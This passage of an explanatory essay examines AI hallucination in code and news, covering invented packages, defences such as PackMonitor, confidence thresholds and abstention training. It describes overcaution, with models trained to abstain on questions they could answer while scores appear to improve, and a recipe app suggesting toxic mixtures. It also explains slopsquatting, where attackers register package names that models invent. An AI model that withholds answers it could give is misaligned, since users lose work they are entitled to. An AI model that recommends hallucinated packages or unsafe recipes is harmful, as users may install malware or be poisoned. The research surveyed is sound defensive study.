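smooth = statistics.moving_average(sales, 7)
print(longest_rise(smooth))
```

The model made up the routine `longest_rise` for this request. It compares each day with the next, adds one to a count if sales rose, and resets the count to zero if they didn't. Given sales of 3, 5, 8, 4 and 6, it returns 2, which is correct because sales rose twice in a row. That answer is correct whether or not anyone has written this routine before.

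Python's `statistics` module can compute means and medians, but the function `statistics.moving_average` is made up.

The comment (the line starting with #) is false because the routine returns the length of the longest rise, not the day it began. A reader who trusted the comment would conclude from the test that the rise began on day 2, when it began on day 1.

Some parts of a program therefore have to match something that already exists, while others are meant to be new. A library defines the names of its functions and their parameters (the settings a function accepts), so a model can only get those names right or wrong. The program can combine those functions in any way that does the job. A name that has to match a library in one program can also be a free choice in another. If the model had defined its own `moving_average` function instead of looking for one in `statistics`, it could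 have used any name and the program would have worked.

| Part of the program | What it has to match | What exposes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a package | The real package that the user needs | Trying to install it, unless someone has registered the wrong name |
| Function or parameter from a library | The installed version of the library | Usually, running that line |
| New routine | The user's purpose | Tests |
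| Comment | The code it describes | A careful reader |

Users can reasonably demand that code completion get names and comments right. But a new routine has no original to match, and a tool that could write only existing routines would just retrieve old code.

### Packages that don't exist

A package is a bundle of code that someone has published for others to use. Programmers download Python packages from a public registry called PyPI and JavaScript packages from one called npm. Anyone can upload a package to either.

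Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models name packages that don't exist. They tested 16 models, most near the top of a coding leaderboard in January 2024. About half of their prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. For the rest, a language model turned descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks. The models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected package names from any installation commands in the answers, and asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They then checked every name against complete lists from the two registries.

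Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.6%, and the best open model had 13.6%.

Some of the package names counted as invented may have been real. Modules such as `math` come with Python, so they don't appear in the package registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier methods counted such modules as hallucinations, which inflated the measured hallucination rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

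Models often invented the same package name repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the model gave the same invented name every time, and in 39% it never gave it again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, but a model that invents the same package ten times in a row is making a consistent error. Lowering the temperature won't correct that, although very high temperatures did make models invent many more packages. At its maximum temperature, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of the packages it named.

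Attackers can exploit package names that a model invents repeatedly. An attacker can ask the model many programming questions, note which invented names recur, and upload malicious code under one of them. Anyone who follows the model's advice then installs that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) gives the example of `securehashlib`, a plausible but invented package for protecting passwords. An attacker could register that name and supply code that appears to work but secretly sends the passwords to the attacker.

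Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, tested the idea by registering a harmless package called `huggingface-cli`, which models had often recommended installing even though it didn't exist. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (Willison, 2024) reports that people and programs downloaded it 30,000 times in three months.

The newest measurement is in Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). In April 2026 he gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five newer models, and in November he checked the names against the live registries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented packages, at 3.6%, and GPT-5.4-mini the highest, at 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was at 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared. But the lowest rate was no lower than GPT-4 Turbo's in 2024. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took names only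 from the code and its installation commands and did not ask the models for lists of packages.

All five models invented the same 104 names. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in the study, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

These models are older than today's leading ones, and Churilov did not test coding agents, which can look up a package before recommending it. The security company TrendAI says in *Slopsquatting* that such checks reduce invented packages but don't eliminate them.

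### What the remedies did to the code

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two open models. First, they retrieved short statements about real packages that might suit the task and added them to the prompt. Second, they asked the model whether each package it had named was valid, and had it try again if it answered no. Third, they retrained each model on its own earlier answers, after removing the invented packages. They measured coding ability only for the retrained models, using HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests.

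| Remedy | Invented packages, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented packages, CodeLlama 7B | Problems solved, DeepSeek / CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% | 51.4% / 19.6% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% | Not tested |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% | Not tested |
| Retraining | 2.7% | 10.3% | 25.3% / 16.4% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% | Not tested |

Retraining removed most of the invented packages, but it also halved the number of problems that DeepSeek Coder could solve. The training examples may explain much of this loss. They paired tasks and programs with lists of packages, so the models practised listing packages rather than writing code. The result therefore may not show that a model can't lose its errors without losing its abilities.

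In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later built software that removes invented package names without affecting the rest of the program. It does nothing until the model writes `pip install`, the command that installs a Python package. It then gives zero probability to every token that can't lead to one of the 706,618 names on its list from PyPI, and it lets the name end only where a listed name ends. After that, the model continues without restriction.

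On five small models, the share of invented packages in these commands fell to zero from between 3% and 8%. The models' HumanEval scores did not change. This was expected, because HumanEval consists of short functions that give a model little reason to install anything, but it confirms that the software doesn't interfere when it isn't needed. The damage from retraining was therefore caused by that method rather than by the reduction in invented packages.

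PackMonitor guarantees that a package exists, but not that it is the right one. Suppose the list contained only `protobuf`, `google-auth` and `google-cloud-storage`, and the user needed `protobuf`. A model that was about to write the invented name `google-protobuf` would write `google-` and then have to continue with `auth` or `cloud-storage`, giving the user a real package that does something else.

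A list also fails once an attacker has registered an invented name, because the name is then on the list. Spracklen and colleagues rejected simple filtering for this reason. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 of the 823 package names that coding models produced when running on a user's own computer. Half of those packages didn't exist, and the other half had suspicious descriptions or other details. One was `skimage`, although the well-known image-processing package is `scikit-image`. A company can avoid much of this risk by giving PackMonitor its own shorter list of approved packages.

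Models can also invent fewer packages by recommending fewer packages overall. To detect this, Djire and colleagues compared each model's suggestions with real packages whose descriptions resembled the task. They tested seven methods for reducing invented packages on eight small models in four programming languages. Always choosing the most probable token gave the best average balance between avoiding invented packages and making useful suggestions. Retrieval reduced invented packages in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. But when the prompts mentioned invented packages, retrieval and self-checking worked better than methods that only changed how the model chose tokens.

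*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) applies the division between fixed and free parts during training. It marks the tokens in invented package names and trains the model not to produce them, while trying to preserve its ability to write code.

### What running the code exposes

Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that programmers worry too much about invented functions. When the shopkeeper runs the program above, Python stops at `statistics.moving_average` and reports that the module has no function by that name. The shopkeeper can then correct the line or give the error message to the model. Coding agents that run their own programs often fix such errors without help. Prose has no such automatic check, so a reader has to know the subject and read critically to find an invented fact.

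Willison worries less about invented functions than about ordinary bugs. A program can run without an error message and still give wrong results, and tidy code with convincing comments makes people less likely to look for the problem. He advises trying out every program before trusting it.

The argument is persuasive for the shopkeeper's missing function, but it doesn't cover everything a model can invent. Running the code won't expose the false comment, because Python ignores comments. It also won't expose an invented package that an attacker has registered, because the package installs successfully, and its malicious code may run before the program does.

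Some invented parameters also go unnoticed. JavaScript's standard `fetch` function, which requests data from a website, has no setting called `timeout`. If a model writes `fetch(url, { timeout: 5000 })` to make the program give up after five seconds, JavaScript ignores the setting. The program runs normally until a website is slow to answer, and then it may wait much longer than five seconds.

Finally, an error appears only when the program reaches the faulty line. An invented function in a payroll program's code for 29 February could go unnoticed for years. Willison acknowledges that code in rarely used branches has caught him out.

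### What a news summary has to preserve

Readers can't test a news summary by running it, as programmers can with code, and many don't think they need to check it. In BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

One of the largest tests of how AI assistants handle news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Each asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions that weren't in its source.

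Evaluators found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% is not a hallucination rate, because a true answer with no source or too little background could count as having a significant problem. The 20% for accuracy is closer to one, but it includes outdated information as well as fabrication. The study also didn't rate human-written summaries for comparison, and the broadcasters have a stake in the subject, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

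The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test, in which 51% of answers had significant problems, compared with 37% for the BBC in the new study. All four companies have since released newer models, but there seems to be no later round of the study. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The article also reports that 10% of people in an international survey now use chatbots for news.

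When asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France programme without labelling it as satire. It also altered a quotation from the programme and linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer.

A ban on new wording would not be a sensible way to prevent such mistakes. To summarise 800 words in 30, a writer has to leave most of them out and rephrase much of the rest. Suppose an article reports that a council committee voted 5–4 to recommend closing Eastgate library, that the full council will decide in March, and that campaigners claim "300 people use it every week", while the council has counted 180. Here are three possible summaries:

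- "A committee has narrowly backed closing Eastgate library, but the council has yet to decide." The word "narrowly" isn't in the article, but the vote supports it.
- "The council has voted to close Eastgate library." Most of these words are in the article, but the sentence is false.
- "Eastgate library is under threat, although 300 people use it every week." The end of the sentence is an exact copy, but it presents a disputed claim as a fact.

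A summary should therefore be judged on its faithfulness (agreement with its source) and on correct sourcing. As in a program, some parts are fixed. Names, numbers and dates must match the article, quotations must match word for word, and each claim must be attributed to the person who made it. A link must lead to a text that supports the sentence. The writer can choose what to include, in what order and in which words, as long as the result doesn't mislead.

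Even this standard isn't enough if the source is bad. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes a case in which a faithful summary could still mislead. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get their facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend credibility to conspiracy theories. A news assistant has to choose good sources as well as report them correctly.

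### The cost of staying silent

A strict tool may also answer too rarely to be useful. In a September 2025 Hacker News discussion of work by Kalai and colleagues, a commenter called didibus argued that a model that avoids every doubtful answer would constantly refuse to write functions or diagnose faults, which "gets old fast". Didibus thought users would rather have it guess and judge the result themselves.

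Another commenter, sfink, joked about a model that couldn't write a comment for a function that adds two numbers. The model had no information about how large the numbers were or how the computer would handle an overflow, so any comment might be false in some cases.

The value of a guess depends on how easily the user can check it. Suppose a correct code completion saves a programmer ten minutes, and a wrong one wastes two because the error shows up at once. Guessing then saves time on average if the completion has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. If the error would go unnoticed and take ten hours to repair, that chance has to be more than 98%. The objection by didibus is therefore strong for code that a programmer will run straight away, but weak for news summaries, which readers usually have no quick way to check.

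Churilov's results show that a model can look more reliable by returning usable code less often. GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of the packages it named, yet it had the smallest share of responses with an invented package, at 2.2%. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similarly low share of responses with an invented package, at 2.3%, even though it declined or returned no usable code for only 1.3% of the prompts.

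The news assistants in the broadcasters' study had the opposite fault of refusing too rarely. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier test. But the toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study lists both an overconfident tone and refusing legitimate news questions as errors.

Abstaining from a whole task because one part is doubtful is especially wasteful in programming. Suppose a program uses 20 library functions, and a model assigns each name a 98% probability of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 67%. A tool that required at least 90% confidence in the whole program would withhold it, even though nearly all of it is probably correct.

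On Hacker News, mannykannot pointed out that a competent programmer would check whether the function existed and, if it didn't, write it or find another way to solve the problem. But a model has to know when to check, and mannykannot asked whether models are less certain about invented functions than about real ones. Spracklen and colleagues partly answered this question for packages. They asked four models whether particular packages were valid, and three identified the packages they had invented with more than 75% accuracy. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most packages valid, which explains why self-checking hardly helped it. A tool that can consult the package registry doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement.

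Another commenter, amelius, blamed hallucination on two conflicting uses of the same model. Someone who supplies the first two lines of a story wants the model to make up the rest, while someone who asks a question wants facts. Separate tools for fiction and facts would not fully resolve this conflict, because a coding tool has to invent some names and get others right within a single line. In `smooth = statistics.moving_average(sales, 7)`, the model can name the result `smooth` or anything else, but it has to use the library's own name for the function.

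PackMonitor can switch from free generation to a fixed list in the middle of a line because a complete list of packages exists, but there is no complete list of news events. The European media project ChatEurope instead restricts its chatbot to a smaller set of vetted news articles. This keeps out propaganda and satire, but the chatbot can't report anything the articles leave out, and it still has to summarise them faithfully.

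## Can one model be strict about facts and inventive on request?

Altman wanted models to be creative or factual as the user prefers, and a user may want both in one reply. A single line of code can mix names that must match a library with names the model may make up, and ordinary requests can mix fact and invention just as closely. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Write a short story about the birthday of Marta Lindqvist, the piano tuner, and then tell me when the real one was born." A good reply might give the fictional Lindqvist a party on 3 May and then say that the model has no information about the real date.

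To write that reply, a model has to recognise that the user wants a story and then a fact, estimate whether it knows the fact, and word the reply so that the reader can tell which sentences it presents as true. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, argues that producing text without evidence is a normal and necessary part of how a model works, and that such text becomes a hallucination only when the model presents it as if evidence supported it.

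Hintsanen also built a filter that is useful only if the system has already established that the user wants facts. The filter has the model answer three times and measures how far the answers agree. It then rephrases the question and measures how much the new answer overlaps with the original, and it checks what share of the answer's words come from documents the user supplied. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks the answer if their average is below 0.45. When the user asks for a story, the model will write three different ones, so the agreement is only a third. If the overlap after rephrasing is 0.2 and there are no documents, the average is about 0.18, and the filter blocks the story.

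### What developers ask of their models

Leading developers' published guidelines for model behavior already distinguish invention from assertion. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions. Brainstorming, arguing one side of a question, persuasive writing and role-play that the user has set up do not count as lying. Under the constitution, Claude should also be open about how confident it is. Claude may therefore invent a birthday for the fictional Lindqvist but may not present an invented birthday as the real Lindqvist's.

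OpenAI's Model Spec takes much the same position. The 2025 versions tell models not to lie by default, but a user's explicit instructions can override this, which leaves room for role-play. Kalai and colleagues point out that, for factual questions, the document says stating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

These documents set out aims, which a model may not meet. They also can't settle what an unclear request means. A user who asks for "a quotation from a doctor about sleep" may be writing a novel or a newspaper article. The model can ask which, or it can write the quotation and say that it is invented. Either is better than guessing, because a quotation invented for a novel would be a fabrication if it appeared in a newspaper.

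### Temperature as a creativity control

The simplest way to switch a model between facts and fiction would be to change a setting such as temperature, which guides to language models often call the "creativity parameter". Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this description in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) by having a Llama 2 chat model write stories at different temperatures. As the temperature rose, the stories became slightly more novel and, to a greater extent, less coherent. Temperature was unrelated to how typical the stories were of their kind or how well their sentences connected to one another.

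Temperature isn't a good control for accuracy either. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made no statistically significant difference to how many multiple-choice problems models solved.

Later work tried to make high temperatures more usable. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) proposed min-p, a rule that discards any word whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely word's. The aim is to allow surprising words but not nonsense. *Turning Down the Heat* (2025) reanalysed the human ratings behind that proposal and found that min-p did not beat older methods on quality, diversity or the balance between them.

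Even a better rule of this kind would not stop fabrication. In the earlier example, the model gave 1 January a probability of 2% as Lindqvist's birthday, and every other date about 0.27%. If min-p discards anything below a tenth of the top probability, the cut-off is 0.2%, so it keeps all 365 dates. Temperature and min-p change how often the program picks less likely options, but they cannot detect that none of the dates has any support.

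### Confidence targets

OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than none. The difference depends on the question. A made-up meaning for an acronym does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone, and a limit that is too high is worse than one that is too low.

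Their remedy is to state the stakes in the question itself. The user or examiner picks a threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) At 80% confidence, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. At 75%, answering breaks even. At 60%, it loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain.

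The table applies four thresholds to the two OpenAI models compared earlier: o4-mini, which almost never abstained, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half the questions. The scores are for 100 questions.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 75% | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 90% | 9 | −651 | −212 |

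The more cautious model scores higher once errors carry any penalty. But a model that always answered "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both models in the last three rows. Neither model had information about these penalties, so neither could adjust its caution as they increased.

A model that does know the penalty can adjust. Kalai and colleagues report that the cautious model became more accurate than o4-mini when they used "open rubric" questions, which include their own scoring rules. The model had evidently been withholding answers it could give, and an instruction was enough to make it give them. For at least some questions, then, caution is a policy that a user can change, not a loss of ability.

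Stating the threshold in the question also means that one model can be best at every threshold. If the threshold is secret, no model is best for all purposes, because some suit a cautious model and others a bold one. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for giving the most useful answer in which the model is at least t confident, where t is the stated threshold. The model doesn't have to state a percentage, but its answers should become vaguer as t rises. Asked where Marta Lindqvist was born, it might guess Stockholm at a threshold of 10%, reply "in Sweden" at 75%, and abstain at 99%. An examiner can test behavioural calibration by checking whether the error rate falls as it should when the threshold goes up.

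This gives users the control they hoped temperature would provide. A pharmacist can set the confidence threshold at 99%, and a scientist looking for ideas can set it at 5%. A story needs no threshold, because its sentences are not answers. The model still has to label a 5% idea as a long shot, because lowering the threshold doesn't make the idea any more likely to be true.

### How well models follow a threshold

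All this assumes that a model can compare its own confidence with a number in the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on four models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

Each model first had to choose among four options, and its confidence was calculated from the probabilities it gave them. A fifth option was then added for abstaining. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than question difficulty did. But abstaining lost more right answers (about 34 per 100 questions) than it prevented wrong ones (about 23). The prompt had encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although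 every question had one.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed it directly in Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between the model's internal activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it wasn't, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. So the internal signal controls whether the model answers, but is only loosely tied to whether the answer is right.

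Finally, they told the models to abstain below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the right point. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.80 × its confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, the formula gives GPT-4o about a 46% chance of answering, so if a user set the threshold at 75%, it would abstain more often than not when it should answer. It would need to be about 96% confident to have an even chance of answering. Gemma almost ignored the threshold until the researchers rephrased the instruction, and they had to try 20 versions to find the best one.

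These are fairly old models, and nobody had trained them for this task. Their behaviour shows that a language model has something like an adjustable threshold, but a user can't take the number literally.

### Why trained models settle on one answer rate

The same penalties can also be used in training, to teach a model when to abstain. But Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under some conditions, the model learns to abstain on nearly everything, including questions it can answer.

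Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one, and is right 60% of the time. If it answers everything, it loses 0.6 points per question on average, so training makes it answer less often. Ideally, it would stop answering only the hard questions. But the same internal numbers control how readily it answers every question, so training it to answer fewer hard questions also makes it answer fewer easy ones.

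Developers normally rely on a penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent such extremes, but Che and colleagues prove that it fails here. If p is the probability that the model answers, the effects of the reward and the penalty on training are both multiplied by p × (1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. By the time the model has almost stopped answering, both effects are too weak to change its behaviour. Meanwhile, the average score rises from −0.6 towards 0, so a developer watching it would think training was going well.

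They reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, using a mixture of questions chosen to meet the conditions. On 500 questions that the model could answer, the median probability that it would answer fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a comparison run, they removed only the rewards for the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten steps, but started again after more than 6,000.

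The usual training method, which compares a group of replies to the same question, can also erase the size of the penalty. It subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides the result by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one is wrong. The wrong reply gets an adjusted score of −√7, or about −2.6, whether the developer set the penalty at 3 points or 9. If that reply were right instead, it would get about +2.6. When answers are this rare, the model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever threshold the developer intended.

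Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, saw a milder form of this in practice. They trained three models with TruthRL, an established method that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining between −0.5 and 0.5. In theory, that should raise the break-even confidence from 25% to 75%. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions that the model answered changed by less than five percentage points. For example, Qwen3-8B answered between 77% and 79% of a set of trivia questions under all three rewards. These models did not abstain on every question, so Che and colleagues' theory may explain only part of why changing the reward had so little effect.

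### Moving the threshold outside the model

Both groups tested alternatives that take the decision to abstain out of training. Zhang and colleagues call theirs Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS), and offer it as a baseline that future abstention training should beat. They first train the model only to get answers right, so abstaining earns no more than an error, which is the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing. The model then answers every question, and a separate program estimates how likely each answer is to be right. The user sees the answer if the estimate is above a cut-off, and an abstention otherwise.

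The best estimator overall was a probe, a small classifier trained on examples to recognize which patterns in the model's internal activity go with right answers. Another good estimator samples several answers and checks whether they mean the same thing. Developers can raise the confidence cut-off for answering to get fewer errors, or lower it to get more answers, without retraining the model.

To compare TAPS fairly with models trained to abstain, Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off so that both answered the same share of questions. The table shows the percentage of those answers that were wrong, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. The middle column shows results for the same probe on the original models, without the training for accuracy.

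| Trained method | Its errors | Probe alone | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, no reward for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS beat all three, but its small lead over TruthRL came from one model, Qwen3-8B. It did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two models. About 84% of the answers TruthRL withheld were ones the original model would have got wrong. The method that compares several sampled answers reached 85% without any training. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing when to abstain, and it outperformed that method by giving better answers.

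Che and colleagues' version keeps the judgement closer to the model. During training, the model must always answer and must also report its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. Its score is

2 × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + 1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last part rewards an honest report, because the expected score is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. The first part is necessary because honesty alone would reward the wrong thing. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports this would score 0.76 on average for honesty, but if it let its accuracy fall to 10% and reported that, it would score 0.91. With the points for being right, the totals are 1.56 and 1.11, so getting worse no longer pays.

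After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the questions at the chosen threshold, with 94% accuracy. This result comes from a single run. The researchers also read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so they have not shown that the confidence expressed in its written answers would match.

A cut-off outside the model resembles Bown's account of creativity, in which one process produces candidates freely and another judges them. A program could apply the cut-off to factual answers and switch it off for stories without changing the model. But these experiments used only short factual questions, so they don't show how well this would work in a reply that mixes fact and fiction.

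### What happens inside the model

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) identified internal features that affect whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. It found that a group of features representing "can't answer" is active by default when a user asks a question. If the question contains a name the model recognises, other features suppress this group and the model answers. The model answered "basketball" when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it couldn't tell when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially suppressed the "can't answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

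The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. It could get Marta Lindqvist's birthday wrong for the same reason. Her name appears a few times in the training data, which may be enough to suppress the default even though her birthday never appears.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a similar mechanism in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model wrote its first word, they took its highest score for any word that would begin an answer and subtracted its highest score for any word that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

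They tested the models on answerable questions and on unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that lacked the necessary information. The difference was usually lower for the unanswerable questions, so the models had detected signs that something was missing. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the models answered those anyway.

Each of a model's components contributes to this difference, so the researchers could look for the ones that matter. They gave every component a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open) and adjusted all the gates together, first with a push to keep them open and then with a push to close them. The circuit consisted of the components whose gates resisted that push, about 5% of the total in a typical model. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often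 too weak to reverse the decision.

Strengthening the late components would be a crude fix. When Nguyen and colleagues did so moderately, the models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but abstained on more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). A small classifier that read the contributions of the whole circuit chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own preference, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore had useful information that they were not using, and better use of it reduced errors without adding needless abstentions.

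The names of the two groups of components simplify what they do. When the researchers switched off the components that favour answering, the models answered more often, apparently because those components also help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The study also covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't explain why a model gets an answerable question wrong.

### When confidence is a poor guide

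The strongest reason to doubt that a model can separate facts from invention is that its confidence may not be reliable enough. Users can't see a model's internal activity, so they have to rely on what it writes, such as "I'm 90% sure". *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives reasons to distrust such statements.

One way to test a measure of a model's confidence is to pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random and compare their scores. A perfect measure would always be higher for the right answer, and a useless one would be higher half the time. In four models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, confidence calculated from the models' probabilities was higher for the right answer in 62% to 80% of such pairs. The confidence that the models stated, in words or as a number, was higher for the right answer in only 51% to 68%.

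Kumaran later showed each model its own answer and asked whether to give it to a user or abstain. In nearly every case, the model's stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with calculated confidence, the remainder barely predicted correctness but still predicted the decision. The pattern also held in four reasoning models. When a model writes "I'm 90% sure", the figure may reflect how likely it is to give the answer rather than abstain, while readers take it as the chance that the answer is right.

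Checking whether a model gives the same answer twice avoids relying on what it says about its own certainty, but also removes some right answers. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers differed. This reduced both wrong and right answers in all four models.

Checking for consistency also doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time. Hintsanen included ten questions for which two supplied documents gave contradictory answers. The filter let through unjustified answers from GPT-4o on seven of them, because the model kept repeating the answer from one document. Telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient fixed this, but also made it abstain on one of the ten answerable questions. The test was small and used older models.

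Current estimates are therefore good enough to remove many errors, but not all. On questions that are hard for small models, about a quarter of the answers that users would have seen were wrong even with TAPS. A developer can lower that figure by raising the cut-off, but the model will then abstain more often.

### Inventions that must respect facts

Some requests can't be divided into a creative part and a factual part. The recipe app that Bown criticised handled requests of this kind. The New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered it in 2023, and it used a language model to invent recipes from customers' leftover ingredients. In August of that year, the Guardian reported that the app had recommended its "aromatic water mix" as a refreshing drink to a user who entered water, bleach and ammonia. Press reports said the mixture would give off chlorine gas, but bleach and ammonia mainly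 produce chloramines, which are also toxic. Other customers got recipes for sandwiches with ant poison and glue.

The user wanted something new, so the recipe had no original to match. But a recipe implies that the result is safe to eat or drink, and that claim was false.

A confidence target would probably not have helped, because nobody asked the app whether the mixture was safe. The model might well have answered correctly if asked. The app lacked a step to find the factual claims implicit in each invented recipe and check them before the customer saw it. The supermarket warned customers that no person had reviewed the recipes and that they should use their own judgement. That is reasonable advice about whether banana goes with sardines, where a bad guess ruins one dinner, but it is poor protection against a poison that a customer may not recognise.

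The simplest check is a list of permitted ingredients, much like PackMonitor's list of real packages. It would have stopped the bleach and the glue while leaving the model free to combine foods in ways that no cook has tried. But some recipes would still be unsafe, even with ordinary ingredients. Dried red kidney beans contain a toxin that can cause severe vomiting, and a slow cooker may not get hot enough to destroy it if the beans go in raw. A model inventing a bean stew can choose any spices, but the recipe must include boiling the beans first.
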